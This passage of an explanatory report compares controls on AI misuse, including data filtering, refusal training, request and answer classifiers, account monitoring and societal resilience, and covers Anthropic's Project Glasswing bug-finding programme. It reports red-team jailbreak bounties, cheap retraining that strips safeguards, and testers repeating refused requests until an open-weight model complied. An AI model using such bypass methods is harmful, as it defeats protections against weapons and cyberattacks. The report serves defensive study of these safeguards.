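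This advantage has limits even for knowledge. The filtered models could distinguish medicine from other subjects but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Filtering out both would therefore make it harder for a developer to train a model to discuss one and refuse the other. Removing whole documents also worked less well than removing tokens, because the resulting model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

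Biological weapons are therefore a good candidate for filtering, because making one requires a lot of specialised knowledge. Finding software flaws is a poor candidate because, as Bengio and colleagues note, the same coding skill has valuable legitimate uses. Sexual images are harder to classify. The ability to make them looks more like knowledge than a tendency if it depends on having seen nude pictures, but the experiments described here used text and proteins, so they do not settle the question for images.

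Ziosi and colleagues see this uneven record as a problem for the engineering ranking. An AI developer can't assume that changing the training data will work better than a later control until someone has tested that change on the particular harm.

### Filters on questions and answers

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published detailed tests of filters that block dangerous requests and answers. In the first set, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), one classifier checked each request, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through.

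The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the system should allow and forbid. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids explanations of how to purify restricted chemicals. An AI model used the list to write large numbers of sample requests and answers, and the team trained the classifiers on these. When a new danger appears, the company can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

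The team was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal one works on most questions in a field. Someone without training would need reliable answers to many questions to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that worked only once would not be enough. The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype also refused many more harmless requests than later versions did.

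Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to block information on chemical weapons. In automated tests, a model with these classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that the team had kept out of the classifiers' training, compared with 14% for the same model without them. The classifiers increased refusals in everyday use by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

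These classifiers operate outside the model, but they stopped far more attacks than the model's own refusals did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to refusal training, since people design jailbreaks to get past it. A model on its own would refuse many more than 14% of ordinary requests for a poison. But a determined attacker would use jailbreaks.

Anthropic's later work produced filters that need much less computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. Paid testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team counted an attack as a high-risk failure if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

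| Design | High-risk failures per 100,000 test requests | Everyday requests refused, per million | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the request and the answer | 1.87 | 730 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.89 | 380 | 150 |
| A small classifier checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 0.88 | 360 | 27.8 |
| A check on the model's internal activity passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 0.51 | 500 | 3.5 |

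The last design saves money by reusing computation the model has already done. While the model writes an answer, its internal activity contains signs of what the answer is about, and a very simple calculation can detect them. Only about 5.5% of conversations then need the larger classifier. If the first design added about 24% to running costs, as Sharma and colleagues measured for theirs, the last would add less than 1%.

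The fall in computing cost is far too large to be luck, but the evidence that the last design is also safer is weaker. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it, made roughly 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk failure. They would have found about two in that many attempts at the second design's failure rate, and about four at the first's. Finding one instead of two could easily be luck, and even one instead of four is not conclusive.

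Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions from either the third design or the last one. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, but this took considerable effort. Rathi, who works at Anthropic himself, and Radford are more pessimistic, and write that jailbreaks that take little effort to find still defeat this type of control.

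Wrongly refused requests are the other drawback. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.38% in the earlier paper. But the first design in their comparison refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of that improvement. At 0.05%, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them. Most users would never notice, but some groups may be refused more than others. In the team's tests, the check on internal activity flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifiers did, so a chemist could be refused much more often than the average suggests.

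OpenAI also filters in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first classifier checks whether a conversation is about a high-risk subject, such as biology. If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines the conversation. Anthropic's first stage checks for jailbreak attempts instead. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that their new models might help someone make a biological weapon.

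Results that cover several developers are less precise. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The total shows that these models' safeguards could be broken at the time. Without the number of failed attempts, it can't be used to work out how often attacks succeeded or which company's controls were best.

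### Monitoring accounts and checking users

A classifier judges one conversation, but a company can also watch what an account does over weeks. Ziosi and colleagues point out that monitoring mainly detects problems and does not reduce risk directly. It prevents harm only if somebody reacts in time, for example by closing the account or withdrawing a feature. Monitoring can also become less effective over time, as users change their habits and the company changes its models.

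False alarms are a practical problem because so few users are dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of a company's million customers are planning an attack. A monitoring system flags 90 of them, along with 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 1,000 innocent people. Staff would have to investigate nearly 1,100 accounts to find the 90, and they would miss the other ten attackers. If the company automatically closed every flagged account, it would shut out about eleven innocent customers for each attacker.

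A company can avoid some of the trade-off between safety and usefulness by checking who its customers are. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering sensitive biology out of a hosted model and keeping it in a separate database. A vaccine researcher who had passed a check could use both, while other users would get only the model. This would work because a filtered model can still use dangerous information from a document, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering.

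Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, in which developers train a model to keep sensitive knowledge in a small, separate group of parameters. The developer can then remove that group for the general public and keep it for trusted users, without training two models from scratch. Both approaches work only as well as the process for checking users, and both require the developer to keep the full version from leaking.

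### Which controls survive the release of weights?

The table compares what happens to each control once a developer publishes the weights and attackers can work on private copies.

| Control | After the weights are public | What it takes to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Stays in the model | Suitable data, some skill, and less than $100 of computing for the models tested |
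| Suppression during pretraining | Stays in the model | About 20 times as much text as for filtering alone, in a model with a billion parameters |
| Unlearning | Stays in the model, but is fragile | Fewer than 100 examples in some studies |
| Refusal training | Stays in the model, but is fragile | A few hundred steps of retraining, at negligible cost |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Work only if whoever runs the model keeps them | Nothing, since the user can leave them out |
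| Account monitoring and identity checks | Disappear, unless a company hosting the model runs its own | Nothing, for anyone with a private copy |

The order matches the engineers' ranking fairly well for open-weight models, at least where the danger comes from specialised knowledge. It does not match for hosted models, because classifiers stopped many attacks that refusal training missed. Developers who plan to publish their weights have good reason to spend more on the training data, while those who keep their models on their own servers can rely more on software.

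Filtering comes too late for models that people have already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common AI tools for making sexual images of children.

Even when a model is well filtered, some of the work of controlling risk falls to other organisations. Maiwald and colleagues found that their protein models needed examples from a family of viruses to predict that family's proteins well, and that examples from other families were not enough. They take this as encouraging, because restricting access to the most dangerous sequences could make a filter harder to undo. The databases and laboratories that hold those sequences would have to restrict them, and most of these organisations do not develop AI models.

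## When are controls in society needed?

A control inside an AI system is sufficient only if people who want to cause harm have to use a system with that control. The developer of one protein model, for example, cannot stop others from training on dangerous virus sequences, whereas a database's operators can restrict access to them. For the control to be sufficient, the system must also detect harmful use when it happens, and blocking that use must not leave society worse off than allowing it would.

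An AI system can fail to recognize harm in two ways. It may lack the information that would show a request is harmful, or each request may be harmless by itself and the damage may come from many requests combined. Even a control that works inside the system may be a poor choice if someone can stop the harm more easily at a later step. Society therefore needs its own controls in five situations, which often overlap.

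### The capability is available without controls

Some developers release models without safeguards on purpose. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of the French company Mistral, which did this with some of its models so that users could test and improve their own moderation. Even if some countries require safeguards, others probably won't.

The number of developers matters because a criminal needs only one unguarded model. In 2020, training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3. If each of them had an independent 90% chance of keeping strong safeguards on all its models, the chance that all 29 would do so would be about 5%.

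Attacks on computer systems are a current example. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), used two tests to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights stay with the developer. One test had 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or finding a flaw in a program. The other simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

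| Open-weight model | Result on the short tasks | Result in the simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Matched closed models released 4 months earlier | Matched a closed model released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Matched a closed model released 5 months earlier | Did worse than a closed model released 7 months earlier |

AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months from the research group Epoch AI. That estimate covered other kinds of tasks, so the three ranges do not show a steady trend.

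The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though a typical DeepSeek run would not get as far. Safeguards barely slowed the testers, who repeated any request that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused until it complied. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the best closed models in ability but far behind them in safety.

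AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were unusually large advances. If the lag stayed the same, open-weight models would match them between August and November. AISI warned that it could not predict this from its results, and a later test suggests that the largest advances take longer to match. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, was better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software but well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing.

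The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, so the tests are weak evidence about attacks on well-defended companies. They also covered only computer security, and the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. For attacks on software, though, safeguards on the leading closed models will probably delay criminals by months rather than years. That delay prevents harm only if somebody uses the time to strengthen the systems that criminals would attack.

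### The harm depends on information the model lacks

A phishing message can be identical to an honest email about an urgent deadline. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that the malicious part is the linked web page or the attachment, which the model writing the message usually can't access. Guaranteeing that a model never writes a phishing email would therefore require preventing it from writing emails at all.

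Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extended this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. An attacker can divide a phishing attack into steps, such as collecting public information about a company's staff, choosing a target and writing the message. Each step is an ordinary task, and the plan that connects them exists only in the attacker's own program.

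A model that never states a falsehood could still help someone mislead the public. A propagandist could post its accurate summary of a news story with a misleading comment. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading information did 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false information.

A developer could give the model more information about its users, such as their search histories. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose this because it breaks a basic rule of computer security, that a program should have access only to what it needs. It would also create a new store of private data that thieves could steal. They think it is easier to investigate an account after the requests are made, because staff can look at hundreds of them together and may be able to connect them to a real attack.

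An investigation of this kind requires a hosted model, but an email provider can examine the link in a phishing message whether a person, a hosted model or a downloaded model wrote it. Web browsers can also block known malicious sites. These controls work better than refusals because they can use the information that the model lacks.

### The harm builds up over many harmless uses

Suppose a reader asks a chatbot to summarise a newspaper article instead of visiting the newspaper's website. The summary is accurate, and the newspaper loses two cents in advertising revenue. If readers do this 50 million times a year, the newspaper loses $1 million, which might otherwise have paid a dozen reporters. No summary is harmful by itself, so a filter that blocks harmful summaries could not prevent this loss.

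Narayanan and Kapoor list risks that go beyond any single AI system, including growing inequality, the loss of trust between people, the concentration of power and the decline of the free press. They suggest that governments could tax AI companies to fund journalism, or require the companies to negotiate with publishers under a regulator's supervision. Both measures address the overall loss to journalism, so nobody has to decide which AI summaries were harmful.

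A company may notice a slow harm to one of its users, such as a person whose mental health worsens over months of conversations. It is less likely to notice a harm that ten companies each contribute to slightly, such as the closure of local newspapers. Governments and researchers can measure such harms across the whole market, in this case by counting the closures.

Risk can also build up over successive models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even when each new model looks acceptable. It advises developers to review each release and, periodically, the trend across releases.

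### The inside control would block too much good use

A model with no knowledge of virology is less useful to a terrorist, but also to students and to scientists who fight disease. Bernardi and colleagues call this the use-misuse tradeoff. They argue that a society with good defences against misuse can allow more of the good uses.

The severity of the tradeoff depends on what the control blocks. Narayanan and Kapoor originally treated sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their argument, because they thought a model could simply refuse to make them. A reader pointed out that an image generator has no way to determine whether the person pictured has consented, so it can prevent these images only by refusing to make any intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the correction but still think this blanket refusal is worthwhile. A general ban on nude pictures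 deprives users of far less than a general ban on emails, so a strict control inside the AI system can be justified for nude pictures but not for emails, even though the system lacks the same information in both cases.

Even where a strict control inside an AI system is practical, it may not be enough. Responsible developers can stop their systems from making nude images, but people can still download altered open-weight generators that make them. Laws against creating and sharing such images apply no matter which program someone uses.

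### A later step is easier to guard

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs more than information. They must obtain materials and equipment, grow a pathogen without killing it or infecting themselves, and find a way to spread it. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments can act on these steps now. For instance, governments could improve the screening of DNA orders, track who has access to dangerous materials, or ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in the defences. These controls would work equally well against someone who learned from a textbook rather than from AI.

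This argument is strongest for steps that stay difficult as AI improves. A model that is good at solving laboratory problems could help a beginner grow a pathogen, but the beginner would still have to get the materials. Controls on suppliers should therefore stay effective longer than defences that rely on attackers lacking laboratory skill. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised an early OpenAI study because it measured whether a language model gave people better access to information than the internet did, but not whether AI could help them obtain a laboratory, chemicals or equipment.

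Other harms are easier to stop at the earlier step. Once a teenager has sent a fake sexual image to a group of classmates, finding and deleting every copy may be impossible. Preventing an app from making the image would be much simpler if the teenager had no other app to use.

### Is safety a property of a model?

The five situations show that society sometimes needs its own controls, but not how much it should rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying how and where people will use it, so defences against misuse should mainly be outside the model. They also want testers to spend less time asking whether a model can be misused, since it always can, and more time finding out what attackers will soon be able to do.

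They see some value in training models to refuse. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever the user intends, and they want models to refuse to produce it. In their 2025 essay, they add that refusals discourage casual offenders and have reduced harmful and biased answers.

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly criticise what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. Such limits worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent material, the techniques for building it are widely known, and the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. Restrictions would have to become stricter every few years to keep working. A leak or a cheaper training method could still defeat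 them, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences. Kapoor and Narayanan write that nonproliferation "relies on a single chokepoint", while resilience spreads defences across society.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about freedom. In the 1990s, the US government treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. Kapoor and Narayanan want a higher standard of justification for rules that respond to harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restrict people who did not cause the harm, or bypass the normal political process. They consider some restrictions mild enough to accept, including voluntary testing before release and limits on chip exports.

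In a reply to the 2024 essay, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe argued that safety is sometimes a property of a model. He thinks some controls belong in the model and others in the software around it or the setting where people use it, and that choosing between them takes skill and careful thought. He objects to general statements that rule out either kind.

Narayanan and Kapoor already allow exceptions, so the disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest and is now about how many exceptions there are. Later experiments support O'Keefe on specialised knowledge. Anthropic's filters blocked nearly all serious attempts to get weapons information and refused very few everyday requests. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right, as they wrote in 2024, that a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering to be certain of not assisting a terrorist. Phishing supports their position, because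 no experiment has produced a way to recognise a malicious email that is identical to an honest one.

The chokepoint argument also needs a qualification, because an attacker can avoid all of one company's controls by switching to another company's unguarded model. A company that filters its training data, trains its model to refuse and monitors its customers may still stop an attacker who defeats one of these controls, but only if the attacker keeps using that company's model.

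### Can society adapt in time?

Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is changing the job market slowly, but he expects it to become dangerous quickly and in many fields. Even a new model's developers cannot predict which dangerous abilities it will have. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he thinks this could justify preventing companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. She calls for urgent work on governance and on aligning AI with human intentions.

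These critics can draw on Narayanan and Kapoor's own 2025 essay, in which they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organisations are slow to change how they work. Electric power took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. Hospitals and schools may be just as slow to adopt new defences. Attackers can move faster, and Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in 2026 that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI.

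A hospital that sets its budget once a year could have trouble with a lag of 4 to 7 months between closed and downloadable models. It might learn in January that a closed model can carry out a new type of attack, and face a downloadable model with the same ability in July, before it has money to respond.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply by pointing to the history of the internet. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a time 15-year-olds could take major websites offline. Companies responded with better browsers, rewards for reporting flaws and faster patching, without restricting who could use a computer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this transition was painful and that government action might have reduced the damage. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI. They also accept that limiting access to a new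 model might help briefly.

Both sides could therefore support holding back a dangerous model for a few months while defenders prepare. When those months ended, supporters of stronger restrictions would try to extend the delay, while Kapoor and Narayanan would rely on the defences society had built.

Much of the preparation would be useful even if their predictions about AI are wrong. The 2025 essay divides resilience policies into four groups:

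- Protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the knowledge and skills that good policy requires, for example by funding research and hiring technical experts into government.
- Preparing directly for AI risks with early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI.
- Spreading AI and the power to regulate it more widely, including through open-weight models.

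Narayanan and Kapoor think people with very different expectations of AI can agree on the first three. They acknowledge that the fourth could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend it with caution.

The most serious weakness of Kapoor and Narayanan's plan, which they acknowledge, is that it relies on a competent government. Resilience requires a government to pass laws, provide money, coordinate its agencies and quickly warn thousands of organisations. They write that the US federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at these tasks, and they blame decades of added procedures and opportunities for groups to block decisions. A president can restrict a few AI companies with much less cooperation, and the companies pay most of the cost. Kapoor and Narayanan still favour repairing the normal political process, because a country will need it for other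 technologies as well. But if the repair takes ten years, their plan offers little protection in the meantime.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) combine several of these positions in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to stay widely available. They want a broad set of defences, including model alignment, and call resilience the most neglected part today. Their view is closer to O'Keefe's than the 2024 essay was, though they still want resilience to become central.

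### The comparison with climate change

Bernardi and colleagues compare capability-modifying measures to cutting carbon emissions, and societal controls to climate adaptation, such as building sea walls. They cite a 2023 estimate from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance.

A country with strict rules for its own AI developers still needs defences in society, because its citizens can download models from abroad. Similarly, a coastal town that has cut its own emissions to zero still needs a sea wall, because most emissions come from elsewhere.

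But partial restraint achieves less with AI than with climate change. If countries responsible for 90% of emissions stopped emitting, warming would slow dramatically. If nine of the ten companies able to build a dangerous model kept theirs private and the tenth published its weights, anyone with enough computing power could use it. The nine careful companies might delay the danger, but they would not reduce it by 90%. Adaptation is therefore more important for AI than one would infer from the climate comparison.

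Adapting to AI is also harder in some ways than adapting to rising seas. A town usually has decades to build a sea wall, but criminals may get a new AI tool within months and, unlike the sea, they search for weaknesses.

Many people want AI that understands biology or finds software flaws, whereas nobody wants carbon dioxide in the atmosphere for its own sake. Good defences would let a society keep more of the benefits of such AI, which is why Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation could make it safer to release models openly.

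### Matching a model's release to a society's defences

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agreement among researchers on priorities for AI safety, added societal resilience to the three main research areas in the 2025 version: risk assessment, the development of safe systems and the control of systems in use. The contributors added it because growing numbers of accidents and cases of misuse showed that prevention alone was not enough. Evidence that resilience works is still limited, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described efforts to build it as uneven and largely untested.

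To improve resilience, a government first has to know where its country is weak. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to assess how vulnerable a country is to AI risks and how well it could cope with them, using indicators like those researchers use for other dangers. Tests of a model's abilities do not measure how well the country's hospitals or power companies would respond.

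Some proposals would use such information to decide which models a developer may release. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues suggested that developers should publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that they and others can manage the risks, and that governments should meanwhile invest in preparedness. In November 2026, Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, made the link to society more explicit in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They assess risk along four dimensions.

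| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment (E) | Where people use the model, and under what rules and oversight | People can use it anywhere, and the developer cannot watch |
| Threat source (T) | Who or what could set off the harm, from criminals to honest mistakes | Every kind of user gets the model at once |
| Enabling capability (C) | The abilities that make the harm possible | Attackers can retrain the model, so assessors must consider the worst version of it |
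| Societal resilience (R) | How well society can withstand the harm and recover | Defenders can also study the model and adapt it to their needs |

The first three dimensions (E, T and C) determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth (R) determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the first amount exceeds the second. Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in the software of water companies. Publishing it might be acceptable in a country where those companies repair flaws within days, but not in one where they take a year. The release could become acceptable later if the slower companies repaired flaws faster.

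The threat dimension covers four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. Ordinary users may not know how to remove a model's safeguards, but a professional team can remove them and publish the altered model for anyone to use. The model's developer cannot assume that only experts will have an unguarded version, so the framework sets a stricter limit on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

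The assessment places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights with ordinary precautions. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. The framework cites Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Selected security partners tested the model first, then other users got access through the company's servers, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety tests.

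The framework relies on an overall judgement rather than a formula for comparing the four dimensions, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones. The company that wants to publish a model may also assess it, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

Resilience can rise or fall after a release. Defenders might use the model to improve their systems faster than attackers learn to exploit them. But a government could cut its computer security budget the following year. The developer cannot take back published weights, so if the model moves into the red zone, only hosting sites, governments and other organisations can still limit the damage.

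The framework refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but a model on a public website reaches every society at once. A developer could reasonably decide that its own country is ready for a model and, by publishing it, put unprepared countries at risk.

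## What happened when AI began finding software flaws in large numbers?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it would not release to the public. Anthropic (2026) described the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair their code before criminals had a comparable tool. The limit on access was an inside control meant to allow time for a societal one, the repairs.

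About 50 organisations had access at first, and the partners named at the launch included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the programme had reached well under 1% of them. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* reports that by October the company had merged Glasswing with its scheme for vetting security professionals and created three levels of access.

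### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The partners soon found more flaws than they could easily handle. By 22 May, they had found more than 10,000 that Anthropic rated high or critical in severity, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

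Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. When the model reports a possible flaw, a security firm checks whether it is real and how serious it is. Anthropic then reports confirmed flaws to the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers write a patch, which everyone who uses the software then has to install. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed 91% as real, but only 62% as serious.

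Anthropic publishes running totals, which it updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
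| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, but the number without a known patch almost tripled. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an independent check will be false alarms. But eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* points out that a patch may not have reached the people who use the software.

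A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, according to Anthropic. That average presumably covers only finished patches, and in May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Several told Anthropic they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster because they don't have to wait for a volunteer to read a stranger's report. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that used a weaker, publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

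Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck considers Glasswing's results poor. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published that year, and found evidence of attackers exploiting only two of them. The low number exploited could mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that the programme worked, since it aimed to get flaws patched before attackers learned of them.

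Garrity's evidence about false alarms is harder to dismiss. Flaws had become easy to find, but people still had to check them. A newer Anthropic service sends maintainers findings that no human has reviewed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from this service and confirmed six as minor, with nine still to assess.

### How long did the head start last?

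In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber already outperformed a newer Anthropic model, Mythos 5, on key tests that month, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But organisations had to register to use OpenAI's most capable security models, so criminals could not simply download one.

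Open-weight models were a few months behind closed ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government test, found that the model's security skills were similar to those of a closed model four months older. On 14 August, Z.ai announced its successor, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published them.

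Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis, that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In one test reported by Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, the Chinese model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The head start therefore lasted about 20 weeks, from early April to late August, which is at the early end of the range implied by AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag. Even during those weeks, attackers could have found some of the flaws despite Anthropic's restriction. Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without a model like Mythos.

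### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls a period like this an adaptation buffer. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that only a few companies can afford to build the first model with a dangerous ability, but the cost then falls until many others can. Society can use the time in between to prepare. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, Toner prefers preparing to trying to stop the ability from spreading.

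A developer cannot make the buffer last as long as it likes, because competitors are working on similar models. But it can end the buffer early by releasing its own model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic avoided that by restricting Mythos Preview, though the delay helped only to the extent that people used it to repair their systems.

Suppose attackers get the new ability in week *B*, and an organisation finishes installing its repairs in week *T*. They can use it to exploit the old flaws for *T* − *B* weeks, or not at all if the repairs come first. The table uses a buffer of 20 weeks and invented repair times.

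| Organisation | Repairs installed | Weeks exposed with the buffer | Weeks exposed if everyone had the model from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software company starts at once and needs 12 weeks | Week 12 | 0 | 12 |
| A hospital starts at once and needs 42 weeks | Week 42 | 22 | 42 |
| A hospital starts when attackers get the ability and needs 42 weeks | Week 62 | 42 | 42 |

The buffer protects the software company completely. It also spares the prompt hospital 20 weeks of exposure, even though that hospital finishes late, but it does not help the hospital that waits.

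A hospital often has to wait for someone to write a patch before it can install it. Delays earlier in the process therefore leave less time for everyone who comes later. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious open-source flaws and confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. Z.ai's delay was only two weeks. Maintainers might have patched one serious flaw in that time, but their users would have had no time to install the patch.

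By convention, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately and waits about 90 days before publishing it, which gives the software's maker time to produce a patch and a deadline for doing so. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens Anthropic's waiting period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, starting with reports the company makes in January 2027. The 90-day convention was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, but Anthropic now sees other people rediscovering flaws more often as models improve.

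Garrity's figures fit this explanation. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's public records rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, though a change in record-keeping may explain part of such a sudden jump.

A shorter deadline gives attackers less time to find an unpatched flaw on their own. But if the maintainers miss the deadline, publication reveals a flaw that attackers can still exploit. Anthropic accepts that some flaws, such as those in critical infrastructure, take longer to fix, and says it will agree on a separate timetable for them.

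### Patches that break things

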